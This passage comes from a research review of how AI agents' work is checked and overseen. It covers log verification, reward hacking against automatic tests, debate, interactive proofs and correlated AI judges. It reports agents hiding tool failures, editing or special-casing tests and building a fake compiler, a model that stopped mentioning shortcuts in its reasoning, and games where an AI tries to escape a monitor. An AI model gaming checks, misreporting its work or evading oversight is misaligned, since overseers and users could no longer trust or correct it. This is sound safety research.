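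Another option is to check a program's actions instead of predicting them. Cohen's proof is about judging a program from its code, before it runs. An operating system can block forbidden changes when a program attempts them, which would stop V at step 3. Likewise, software can check every entry in a log of an AI agent's completed actions against a permission rule, because the log is finite. This check catches only actions that somebody thought to forbid, and the log must be complete.

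### Turning an agent's log into logic

A rule such as "never open this folder" is easy to apply to a log, but many instructions to AI agents are less precise. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method in which an AI model extracts facts from the log and a logic solver combines them.

Their simplest example is a trip to Paris. The user sets a budget of $800 and says that if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on March 16 and a $300 hotel stay that begins on March 15. FormalJudge then works through four steps:

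1. An AI model breaks the user's request into small factual questions, such as whether the agent booked a flight.
2. An ordinary program reads prices, dates and other values that the log stores in a fixed format. The model answers the remaining questions from the relevant parts of the log.
3. The model writes the requirements as logical conditions. The total cost must be no more than the budget and, if there is a flight, the check-in date must be no earlier than the arrival date.
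4. The solver tests the conditions. The cost passes, because 750 is less than 800, but March 15 is earlier than March 16, so FormalJudge rejects the booking.

An AI judge that reads the whole log at once might notice the acceptable price and overlook the one-day error.

The same method can use a rule to detect one kind of dishonesty. In another example, a user asked an agent to read a document on media ethics and summarise the three most contentious dilemmas. The agent's file reader failed, but the agent wrote a polished memo without mentioning the failure. An AI judge that read the log directly and another that reasoned step by step both called this honest. FormalJudge extracted three facts: a tool had failed, the agent had given a substantial answer, and it hadn't disclosed the problem. From these, the solver returned a verdict of "deceptive".

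Zhou and colleagues tested the method on logs from seven AI models, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The table gives average accuracy across those models. The middle column shows the results when the judge wrote its own Python program to check each log.

| Test | Direct judgement | Judge writes a program | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe behaviour) | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
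| VitaBench (the user's requirements) | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers (made-up results) | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

FormalJudge had the highest score for every model on every test, but the size of the improvement is hard to interpret because most of the labels came from AI models, including Claude Opus 4.5 itself. The scores therefore partly measure how often AI models agree with one another.

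The labels for Deceivers came from the design of the experiment. The researchers broke the agents' tools, and an agent would count as deceptive if it gave a substantial answer without disclosing the problem. One of FormalJudge's conditions is almost exactly this rule in logical notation. The high score is therefore good evidence that a model can extract those facts reliably, but weaker evidence that the method would recognise deception its designers hadn't described. The same caution applies to another result from this test, in which a 7-billion-parameter judge was more than 90 percent accurate on logs from an agent about ten times its size.

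The solver may also account for less of FormalJudge's advantage than it seems to. Once the facts are fixed, checking that 750 is no more than 800 takes no advanced logic. Zhou and colleagues argue that a formal proof is more trustworthy than a Python program, which can have bugs, but a correct Python program would give the same answer here. For Deceivers, FormalJudge used 15 carefully chosen questions, each with only the relevant part of the log, so much of its advantage may have come from asking better questions.

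The model extracts the facts and writes the conditions, and no proof covers either step. The solver guarantees only that the verdict follows from them. If the model misread the arrival date as March 15, the solver would approve the Paris booking. The conditions can also be wrong, as one is in the example. The user wanted the hotel stay to start on the day of arrival, but the condition also accepts any later day. A stay beginning on March 17 would pass, leaving the traveller without a room for the first night. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most of FormalJudge's remaining errors come from breaking down the request and extracting the facts, and that formal verification can't fix them.

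FormalJudge also let agents revise their work after seeing its feedback. Over three rounds, Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 70.7 to 99.8 percent, and a small Qwen model's rose from 30.8 to 49.4 percent. The feedback included the formal conditions, so an agent could revise its work to satisfy them even where they differed from what the user wanted.

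## What happens when AI systems are trained against an automatic check?

A model trained with verifiable rewards gets better at passing the check but not necessarily at the task, because training also reinforces attempts that passed for the wrong reason. If a shortcut is easier to find than a real solution, a model that first finds it by accident can learn to use it regularly, a form of reward hacking that doesn't require any intention to cheat.

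### A program that stores the answers

Suppose a model has to write a program that adds up the digits of a positive whole number. The check consists of three tests: 12 should give 3, 99 should give 18, and 305 should give 8. One attempt really does add up the digits. Another contains only a list:

- If the number is 12, return 3.
- If the number is 99, return 18.
- If the number is 305, return 8.
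- Otherwise, return 0.

The second program is wrong for all other positive numbers, because their digits never add up to 0. But both programs pass all three tests and earn the same reward, so training reinforces both.

Hidden tests, which the model can't read, would expose the program that uses a list. Given 47 and 600, that program returns 0 both times instead of the correct digit sums, 11 and 6. A third program, which adds only the last three digits, would pass both the hidden and visible tests. It would fail on 4,821, returning 11 instead of 15, but the tests would catch this only if someone thought to include a number with more than three digits.

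Adding more hidden tests helps catch faulty programs, but a program with a rare fault can still pass many of them. If a program is wrong on a fraction q of inputs and testers pick k inputs at random, it passes every test with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. A program that is wrong on 1 percent of inputs has an 82 percent chance of passing 20 tests and a 37 percent chance of passing 100.

Hidden tests are also less useful if developers compute the training reward from them. The model still can't read the tests, but training reinforces any program that passes them, so the three-digit program would earn the full reward every time.

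### Two ways a check can fail

A check can fail because it applies its criterion incorrectly or because the criterion itself is wrong. If someone had typed 7 as the digit sum of 305, the test would reject every correct program and reward one with a special case for 305. The three tests above contain no mistakes, but they show only that a program works on three numbers, and the developers wanted one that works on all numbers. Content ID has the same problem when it correctly matches a recording claimed by someone who doesn't own it. A typing error is easy to correct once someone notices it, but replacing a criterion requires working out what else to measure.

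In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured how a wrong criterion affects training. They trained a small model to explain why a set of security rules had allowed or blocked a request. The rules covered 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to work out exactly which facts had determined each decision. An explanation lost credit for leaving out relevant facts or including irrelevant ones. The researchers trained copies of the model against this exact score and against weaker checks. Throughout training, they recorded the exact score, which started at 0.73.

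| What the training check measured | Score on that check after training | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Whether the listed facts were enough to determine the decision | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| How many of the relevant facts the model listed | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Whether the model stated the right decision | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The check in the second row correctly measured whether the listed facts were enough. But a list of every fact is always enough, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one case it listed eight facts when only three mattered. With the check in the last row, nearly every attempt stated the right decision and received the same reward, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave the model nothing to learn from.

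Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often each check ranked the worse of two explanations higher. The check for enough facts did so 21 percent of the time. A check with random errors on 5 percent of the facts did so only 4 percent of the time, but with errors on 30 percent of the facts, it did so 31 percent of the time. A check that misapplies its own criterion can therefore be fairly harmless or very harmful, depending on how often and in which direction it errs.

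The task was narrow and the models were small. Training against the check for enough facts did harm in all ten repeat runs, but the amount of harm varied, and in three runs it was small enough to be due to chance.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

In most coding tasks, it is hard to tell a shortcut from a real solution. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) notes that researchers often have AI judges read an agent's reasoning afterwards. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided the problem by using tasks that could not be passed honestly, so any pass had to be a shortcut.

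Researchers altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the task description. Sometimes they changed one expected value. In one task, for example, the correct count of certain numbers between 10 and 20 was 2, but the altered test required 3. In other versions they added a second test that contradicted the first. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. A model could therefore pass only by breaking these instructions.

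On tasks that required fixing a fault in real software, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of those with one altered value and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9 percent of the short programming puzzles with one altered value. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote special cases for the tested inputs, like the list of digit sums.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models cheated. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under the loosest instructions and 1 percent under the strictest, while OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time under the strictest. On the software tasks, letting a model stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

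ImpossibleBench tested finished models, so it can't show that training caused the cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides some evidence by comparing two closely related DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3 took forbidden shortcuts 0.6 percent of the time, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had much more training with automatic rewards, took them 13.9 percent of the time. This is only one pair of models, but the difference is what one would expect if such training encourages shortcuts.

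### High scores on the visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 30 large programming tasks, from a program that reads a common data format to a complete operating system. The agents could see and run tests of individual features. The researchers withheld a second set of tests, which combined the same features as a user might.

All the agents scored close to 100 percent on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. It could join two tables and group records, but it couldn't group records from joined tables.

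The worst case involved a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's coding agent wrote a real compiler that scored 53 percent on the visible tests and 43 percent on the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it made a fake one by storing the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a table of about 2,900 lines. The fake scored 97 percent on the visible tests and 0 percent on the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept the fake because its visible score was higher. The agent's underlying model didn't change during the run, so even without training, people or programs can end up favouring a shortcut when they use a check to choose among attempts.

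Zhao and colleagues use "reward hacking" for the whole difference between scores on visible and hidden tests. The term seems too broad, because they also found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that didn't work together. An honest but careless programmer could produce the same difference. The difference measures how much the visible tests overstate the quality of the work, whatever the cause.

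### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning often reveals when they take a shortcut. In Thaman's tests, 72 percent of reward hacking cases included an explicit rationale for the hack. A developer might therefore want to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. By the end, terms related to reward hacking appeared 61 percent less often in the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone looking for shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have missed these.

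The model probably took more shortcuts as well. Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common, according to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The passage also describes a similar run without the pressure on the model's reasoning, in which mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to larger runs.

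Google meant the penalty to reduce shortcuts, but a model could also avoid it by writing about shortcuts less. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI had reported a similar risk in 2025 in *CoT Monitoring*. Adding a check on written reasoning to the reward helped when training pressure was low, but under strong pressure the models kept cheating and stopped revealing their intent.

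### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

A faulty check can also influence agents whose own training has finished. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on ImpossibleBench problems that each had a faulty test. The instructions told agents not to write special cases for tested inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

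In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. A program labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Because of the faulty test, the program accepted cheats and rejected correct solutions.

Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. This was probably because the teams were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents who were told this cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members who weren't told cheated in 4 of 68. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

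Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, 96 percent of agents copied a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, and 68 percent still did so when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat went on to cheat.

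Vaid suggests two explanations, which could both be true. The "accepted" label may have acted as permission, and the cheat, even when rejected, also showed agents how to pass a test that every correct program failed. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record gave the cheat no label, and 82 percent did if it was labelled "accepted".

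On the first of two problems, cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Seeing an accepted cheat had less effect when a new agent took over. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent started with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

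Training could make such a habit last. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research (2025) taught a model about reward hacking and then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat on them and also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, including in the code for the research project itself. Because the researchers had taught the model how to cheat, the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen without that instruction.

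### How much do better checks help?

Developers can respond by strengthening their checks, varying them and hiding them from the model. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks, presumably because tests help a programmer find mistakes. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored performance on the original tasks and prevented test editing, but the models could still write special cases to pass particular tests.

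Another approach is to give the agent one check to work with and keep a separate one for the final decision, as SpecBench does. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) uses this design for research tasks. The agent can read and sometimes edit the scoring program in its workspace, but a separate program recalculates the result from data the agent can't reach. Vaid similarly recommends labelling work "accepted" only after it passes hidden tests.

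Showing the agent more demanding tests has mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the difference between the agent's scores on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

AI can also search for weaknesses in a check before anyone relies on it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a procedure with three AI agents. One tries to pass the check without doing the task, another repairs the check, and a third confirms that an honest solution still passes. On KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing code for graphics processors, the success rate of attacks fell from 62 percent to zero. On Terminal-Bench, a more varied set of computer tasks, it fell only from 50 to 39 percent. A later method, described in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening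 for Agent Environments* (2026), did better on Terminal-Bench, reducing the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks from 69.9 to 12.1 percent.

These results depend on the attacker. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked AI models to write wrong repairs for 49 software tasks that would still pass the tasks' tests. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing repair that behaved differently from the developers' own fix for 22.4 percent of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, did so for 57.8 percent on average. Some of these differences may not matter to a user, but the comparison shows that a check can seem sound when tested with one model and fail more often with a better attacker.

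Fixing a check can introduce new faults too. When Rajan had an AI model write tests to block the wrong repairs, 61.9 percent of the new tests also rejected the developers' correct fix. The solution was to keep a new test only if the correct program passed it and the wrong one failed. In one collection of training data, this produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong repairs. This method requires a correct fix to compare against, which a developer facing a new problem doesn't have.

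Stronger tests don't always produce a better model. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained copies of a small model on the same 250 programming tasks. Some copies earned rewards by passing the original tests, about three per task, while others were trained with about 105 extra tests per task. Of the rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, nearly half were actually wrong. Yet on new tasks, the models trained with the extra tests did only 0.20 percentage points better, a difference that could easily be chance.

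Before this training, the model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and they didn't become more common over 400 training steps. The weak tests rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to look for more. Zhang found similar results with two other small models, but larger models or longer training might give different results.

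## Can one AI oversee another when there is no reference?

An AI overseer can catch some of another system's mistakes without a reference answer or a checking rule. How many it catches depends on the task, how much weaker the overseer is, and whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Tests, proof checkers and answer keys cover only part of what AI systems do, and an AI judge is unreliable on questions it couldn't have answered itself. Researchers have therefore tried to get more out of weak overseers by training strong models on weaker models' labels, having AI systems argue in front of a judge, and combining several judges' verdicts. They test these methods on tasks with known answers, which they hide from the overseer.

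### Learning from a weaker supervisor

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI trained large models on smaller models' answers. The small models stood in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The large models often became more accurate than their supervisors, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation.

A large student model that merely copied its small supervisor couldn't outperform it. The usual explanation for the improvement is that the student already has the relevant knowledge, and the supervisor's labels, despite some mistakes, show it what the task is. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that the student also improves by learning things from the supervisor that it didn't already know. The study used 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion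 parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The weak labels gave about two-thirds as much improvement as correct labels did. Students gained more on tasks where they and their supervisors had made different mistakes.

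The supervisors were more accurate than the untrained students only because they had already been trained for each task on correct labels, so the method still needs references at an earlier stage. The experiment also doesn't show whether a weak supervisor could catch a model that hides its mistakes, because the students had no incentive to hide theirs.

### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied overseers whose opponents were trying to get past them. They had language models play four games:

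- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them before the killer eliminates too many of them.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is defending the right answer.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program, and another inspects the program for hidden behaviour.
- In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the story and decides who won.

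The researchers scored the players with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If the overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50 percent, and a deficit of 400 points gives about 9 percent. In each game, each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The researchers compared these with its Chatbot Arena rating, a rough measure of general ability based on people's votes on models' answers. A 400-point gap in general ability can be larger or smaller in a particular game. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is far more capable at everything else.

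The table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the overseen system is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | Chance of success | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Helped villagers more than killers |
| Debate | 51.7% | Helped judges but not debaters |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Helped attackers more than inspectors |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Helped monitors but not the escaping AI |

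Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge in Debate would be right half the time by guessing. All four figures fall further as the gap widens, with Debate's approaching 50 percent.

These estimates already assume the most favourable use of intermediate overseers. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller gaps between models make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, all three succeed only 51 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues used lines fitted to the results to calculate the best number of steps for each game.

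The percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts, because the researchers told the models to deceive, the hidden faults were often obvious to people, and describing an escape to a narrator is much easier than escaping. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked. A working backdoor from a strong model was no more likely to fool the inspector than one from a weaker model. Still, the experiments show that the same difference in general ability can matter much more in one kind of oversight than in another.

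The number of times oversight has to succeed also matters. Engels and colleagues point out that small risks accumulate if any failure would mean a permanent loss of control. With a 1 percent chance of failure each time, the chance of avoiding every failure drops below half after 69 occasions.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A weak judge may assess a strong AI system better if a second strong system shows it what to check. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers before a weaker judge.

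Suppose system A's total for a company's 1,024 invoices is $640,000, and system B's is $639,100. The judge has no time to add up all the invoices.

1. The judge asks A to split its total. A says that the first 512 invoices come to $320,000 and the other 512 also come to $320,000.
2. B accepts the first figure but says the second should be $319,100.
3. A splits the disputed half in the same way, and B again says which part is wrong.
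4. After ten splits, only one invoice is in dispute. A says it is for $1,000, and B says it is for $100.
5. The judge opens the invoice and sees $100.

The judge could not check A's whole total, but the debate required only ten small additions and a comparison of one figure with a stored invoice. If A's total is false, at least one of its two halves must be false, so B always has a false figure to challenge. If A's total is true, B has to reject a true figure at some point and loses when the judge opens the last invoice.

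Irving and colleagues also proved that, in principle, debate between two perfect debaters lets a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, however long the computation takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Examining every possible game could take longer than the age of the universe, but two perfect players can play a single game while the judge watches to see who wins.

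Real debaters aren't perfect. A later version, doubly-efficient debate, requires only a practical amount of computation from them. It still assumes, as *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) points out, that the two systems have equal abilities and the right incentives, and that one of them is truthful. Irving and colleagues had acknowledged that honesty is a winning strategy only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

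### Arguments too long to refute

B can easily refute a lie about the invoices by adding up each half to see which one is wrong. Suppose instead that A defends a false scientific conclusion with thousands of plausible steps. B may have good independent evidence that the conclusion is false but still be unable to find the faulty step. If B challenges steps at random, nearly all of them will be sound, and the judge will have good reason to side with A. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A newer design, prover-estimator debate, is meant to reduce it.

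Dividing an argument into small pieces also doesn't guarantee that people will judge the pieces well. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) recalls a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

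### Does debate help human judges?

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer that may be wrong. In several early studies, debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate did better than consultancy. When the judge could see the same information, the advantage usually shrank or disappeared. Much of the early success may therefore have come from the debaters supplying evidence rather than from the judge assessing it better.

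In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave debaters no hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, and asked human judges to choose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. For instance, someone who thought supersonic airliners had never existed would probably misjudge a statement about American policy towards them in the 1970s.

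Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate. It went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after a consultancy, but that difference could easily be chance.

The improvement is smaller than it looks. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy, so about half the rise could come from people who lost faith in a false belief and then guessed. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. When the researchers asked another group a different question on the same topic after the debate, accuracy rose by eight points, but that too could have been chance. Even so, people did better than chance after a debate between systems that knew far more than they did, while a single persuasive adviser did not help them do so. The study's five human experiments included 507 judgments in total.

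### Does it help AI judges?

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, though this drop could be due to chance. Both AI judges were still much more accurate than the people. Because they already knew most of the answers, debate had fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to overturn.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a clearer account of when debate helps. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. A second copy of the model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge saw the whole problem and solution, but not the tests or stored answers that the researchers used to score its verdict. The last column shows how much the critic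 raised the judge's macro-F1 compared with a one-sided defence.

| Task | Debater, with share solved alone | Judge, with share solved alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | 14.0 points |
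| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% | 15.7 points |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. A good criticism might name an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can then work through that one case. As a result, the share of wrong solutions that the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

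In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked solutions much less often once a critic had responded, and tended to report the disagreement without investigating it. Being better at solving problems wasn't enough to make a model a useful critic. When each model worked alone, Qwen3.5-35B outscored its judge by 13 percentage points but didn't help it as a critic, while Qwen3.5-122B led by less than 9 points and helped a great deal.

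One criticism provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. If this holds more widely, an overseer could skip the debate and ask one capable critic for a specific, checkable fault. But five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and every problem had an answer that software could check. A critic can prove a program is faulty by giving an input that makes it fail, but there may be no equivalent proof for a research plan.

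Another difficulty is that training with debate can teach the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues mention two studies from 2026. In one, the debaters learned to do this, although the training also improved their mathematical reasoning. In the other, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's verdicts.

### Questioning a single untrusted system

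Oversight is meant to find out whether either of two AI systems can be trusted, so assuming that one of them is truthful is awkward. Interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s, avoid this assumption. A weak verifier questions a single powerful prover that may be lying. A correct claim should pass, and a false one should almost always fail no matter how the prover answers.

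In July 2026, Chen and colleagues extended the method to computations that consult an oracle, which can be a database or a person whose judgement counts as correct. The verifier must have an exact description of how the computation turns the input and the oracle's replies into a result, so the protocol can't judge whether an arbitrary answer from an AI system is right. Nobody has such a description for deciding whether a research plan is promising. The arithmetic inside the AI model could serve as the computation, but a proof would then show only that the model gave that answer.

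The protocol also requires that either the oracle has a simple algebraic form or the computation is robust, which means that changing a small share of the oracle's replies wouldn't change the result. Some such condition is necessary, because other researchers have proved that no efficient protocol works for every computation that uses an oracle.

Suppose an expert could assess each of a contract's 10,000 passages, and the contract passes if most are acceptable. If changing 1 percent of the assessments would not change the correct result, a lying AI system has to misreport more than 1 percent of them to reverse it. The verifier can ask the expert to assess 300 random passages and has a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one lie. The rest of the protocol confirms that the system combined the assessments correctly. But if one unacceptable clause is enough to fail the contract, the AI system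 needs to lie about only one passage, and 300 random checks will probably miss it. Many tasks that people worry about are like this second case, such as finding a single backdoor in a large program.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the verifier's work by letting it rewind the prover. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another, which is possible with software but not with a human witness. The prover can't adjust its second answer to fit the first, because it no longer remembers the first question. The method still requires a robust computation, and the verifier must read the description of that computation once in advance. The prover must also have no memory outside the saved state, such as a file where it could leave itself a note.

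The researchers tested their protocol on computations that made up to 67 million calls to a program for recognising handwritten digits. The verifier typically needed only about 76 calls. Verification became faster than repeating the computation at about seven million calls, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time. This shows that the protocol can be practical for a fully specified computation, but these tests didn't cover the open-ended work of a language model.

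In both protocols, the human's judgement defines what is correct. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the human as a verifier who makes mistakes. In their example, an AI system reports no conflicts in a conference schedule, and the organiser checks randomly chosen speaker and room requirements against fixed records. The organiser rejects the schedule at the first failed check and accepts it after enough checks pass.

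If a schedule breaks 10 percent of its requirements, it has about a 5 percent chance of passing 29 random checks. But if the organiser also misreads the records in 2 percent of checks, a faultless schedule has only a 56 percent chance of passing all 29. Adding checks makes the organiser less likely to accept a bad schedule but more likely to reject a good one. Zhang and colleagues work out which numbers of checks keep both risks acceptable, but their calculation requires reliable limits on how often a check misses a fault and how often a person makes a mistake. They tried a related method with AI models in both roles on difficult exam questions. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

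### When do extra judges help?

Another response to an unreliable judge is to ask several and take a majority vote. If three judges each err 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three of them err:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4 percent.

The majority of five such judges would be wrong 5.8 percent of the time. But if all the judges err on the same items, the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time, however many judges there are.

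*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses a formula for the cases in between. Let p be a judge's average accuracy and ρ the correlation between judges' errors. Some items are harder than others, so the formula gives each item its own chance q of a correct verdict, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1. The higher ρ is, the more items there are on which nearly every judge is right or nearly every judge is wrong. For three judges who each err 20 percent of the time, the formula gives these results.

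| Correlation between errors | Wrong majorities |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% |
| 0.3 | 16.4% |
| 0.7 | 19.5% |
| 1 | 20.0% |

When Yang and colleagues asked the same model to judge an item several times, they measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 on one difficult test, so extra votes made almost no difference. Juries of different models also did worse than independent judges would have, so mixing models from different companies wasn't enough to make their errors independent.

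Discussion among judges can raise or lower their accuracy. In the study by Carro and colleagues, weighted voting raised human accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the best result for people, but no form of voting or discussion significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges. When only one judge in a panel of similar AI judges started with the right answer, it was more likely to abandon that answer than a lone judge with the wrong answer was to correct itself. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

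### Models that make the same mistakes

Goel and colleagues measured how similar models' mistakes are. Their measure, like Cohen's kappa, removes the agreement expected by chance between models of the same accuracy. It also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident the model is.

They found that AI judges favour models that make similar mistakes to their own. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71 percent of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, which had an answer key, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51 percent to Qwen2.5-7B's 41 percent. The preference extended beyond models from the same company and remained after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

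The researchers also compared 130 models on two multiple-choice tests. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that continues, AI overseers will become less independent of the models they oversee just as people come to rely on them more. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the cause of the trend is unclear.

Newer judges show the same tendency. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied Perplexity's Decider and TypeSafe's Jev, two models that choose among permitted answers without writing any reasoning. The study examined the 84 most confident Decider verdicts that disagreed with the human label, covering essays, conversations and answers to questions. The median verdict of three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) repeated the Decider's error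 in 73 of those cases. It also repeated 82 of Jev's 84 most confident errors.

Counted separately, the three judges repeated the Decider's errors 87 percent of the time, compared with the 48 percent expected if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies still repeated them 80 percent of the time.

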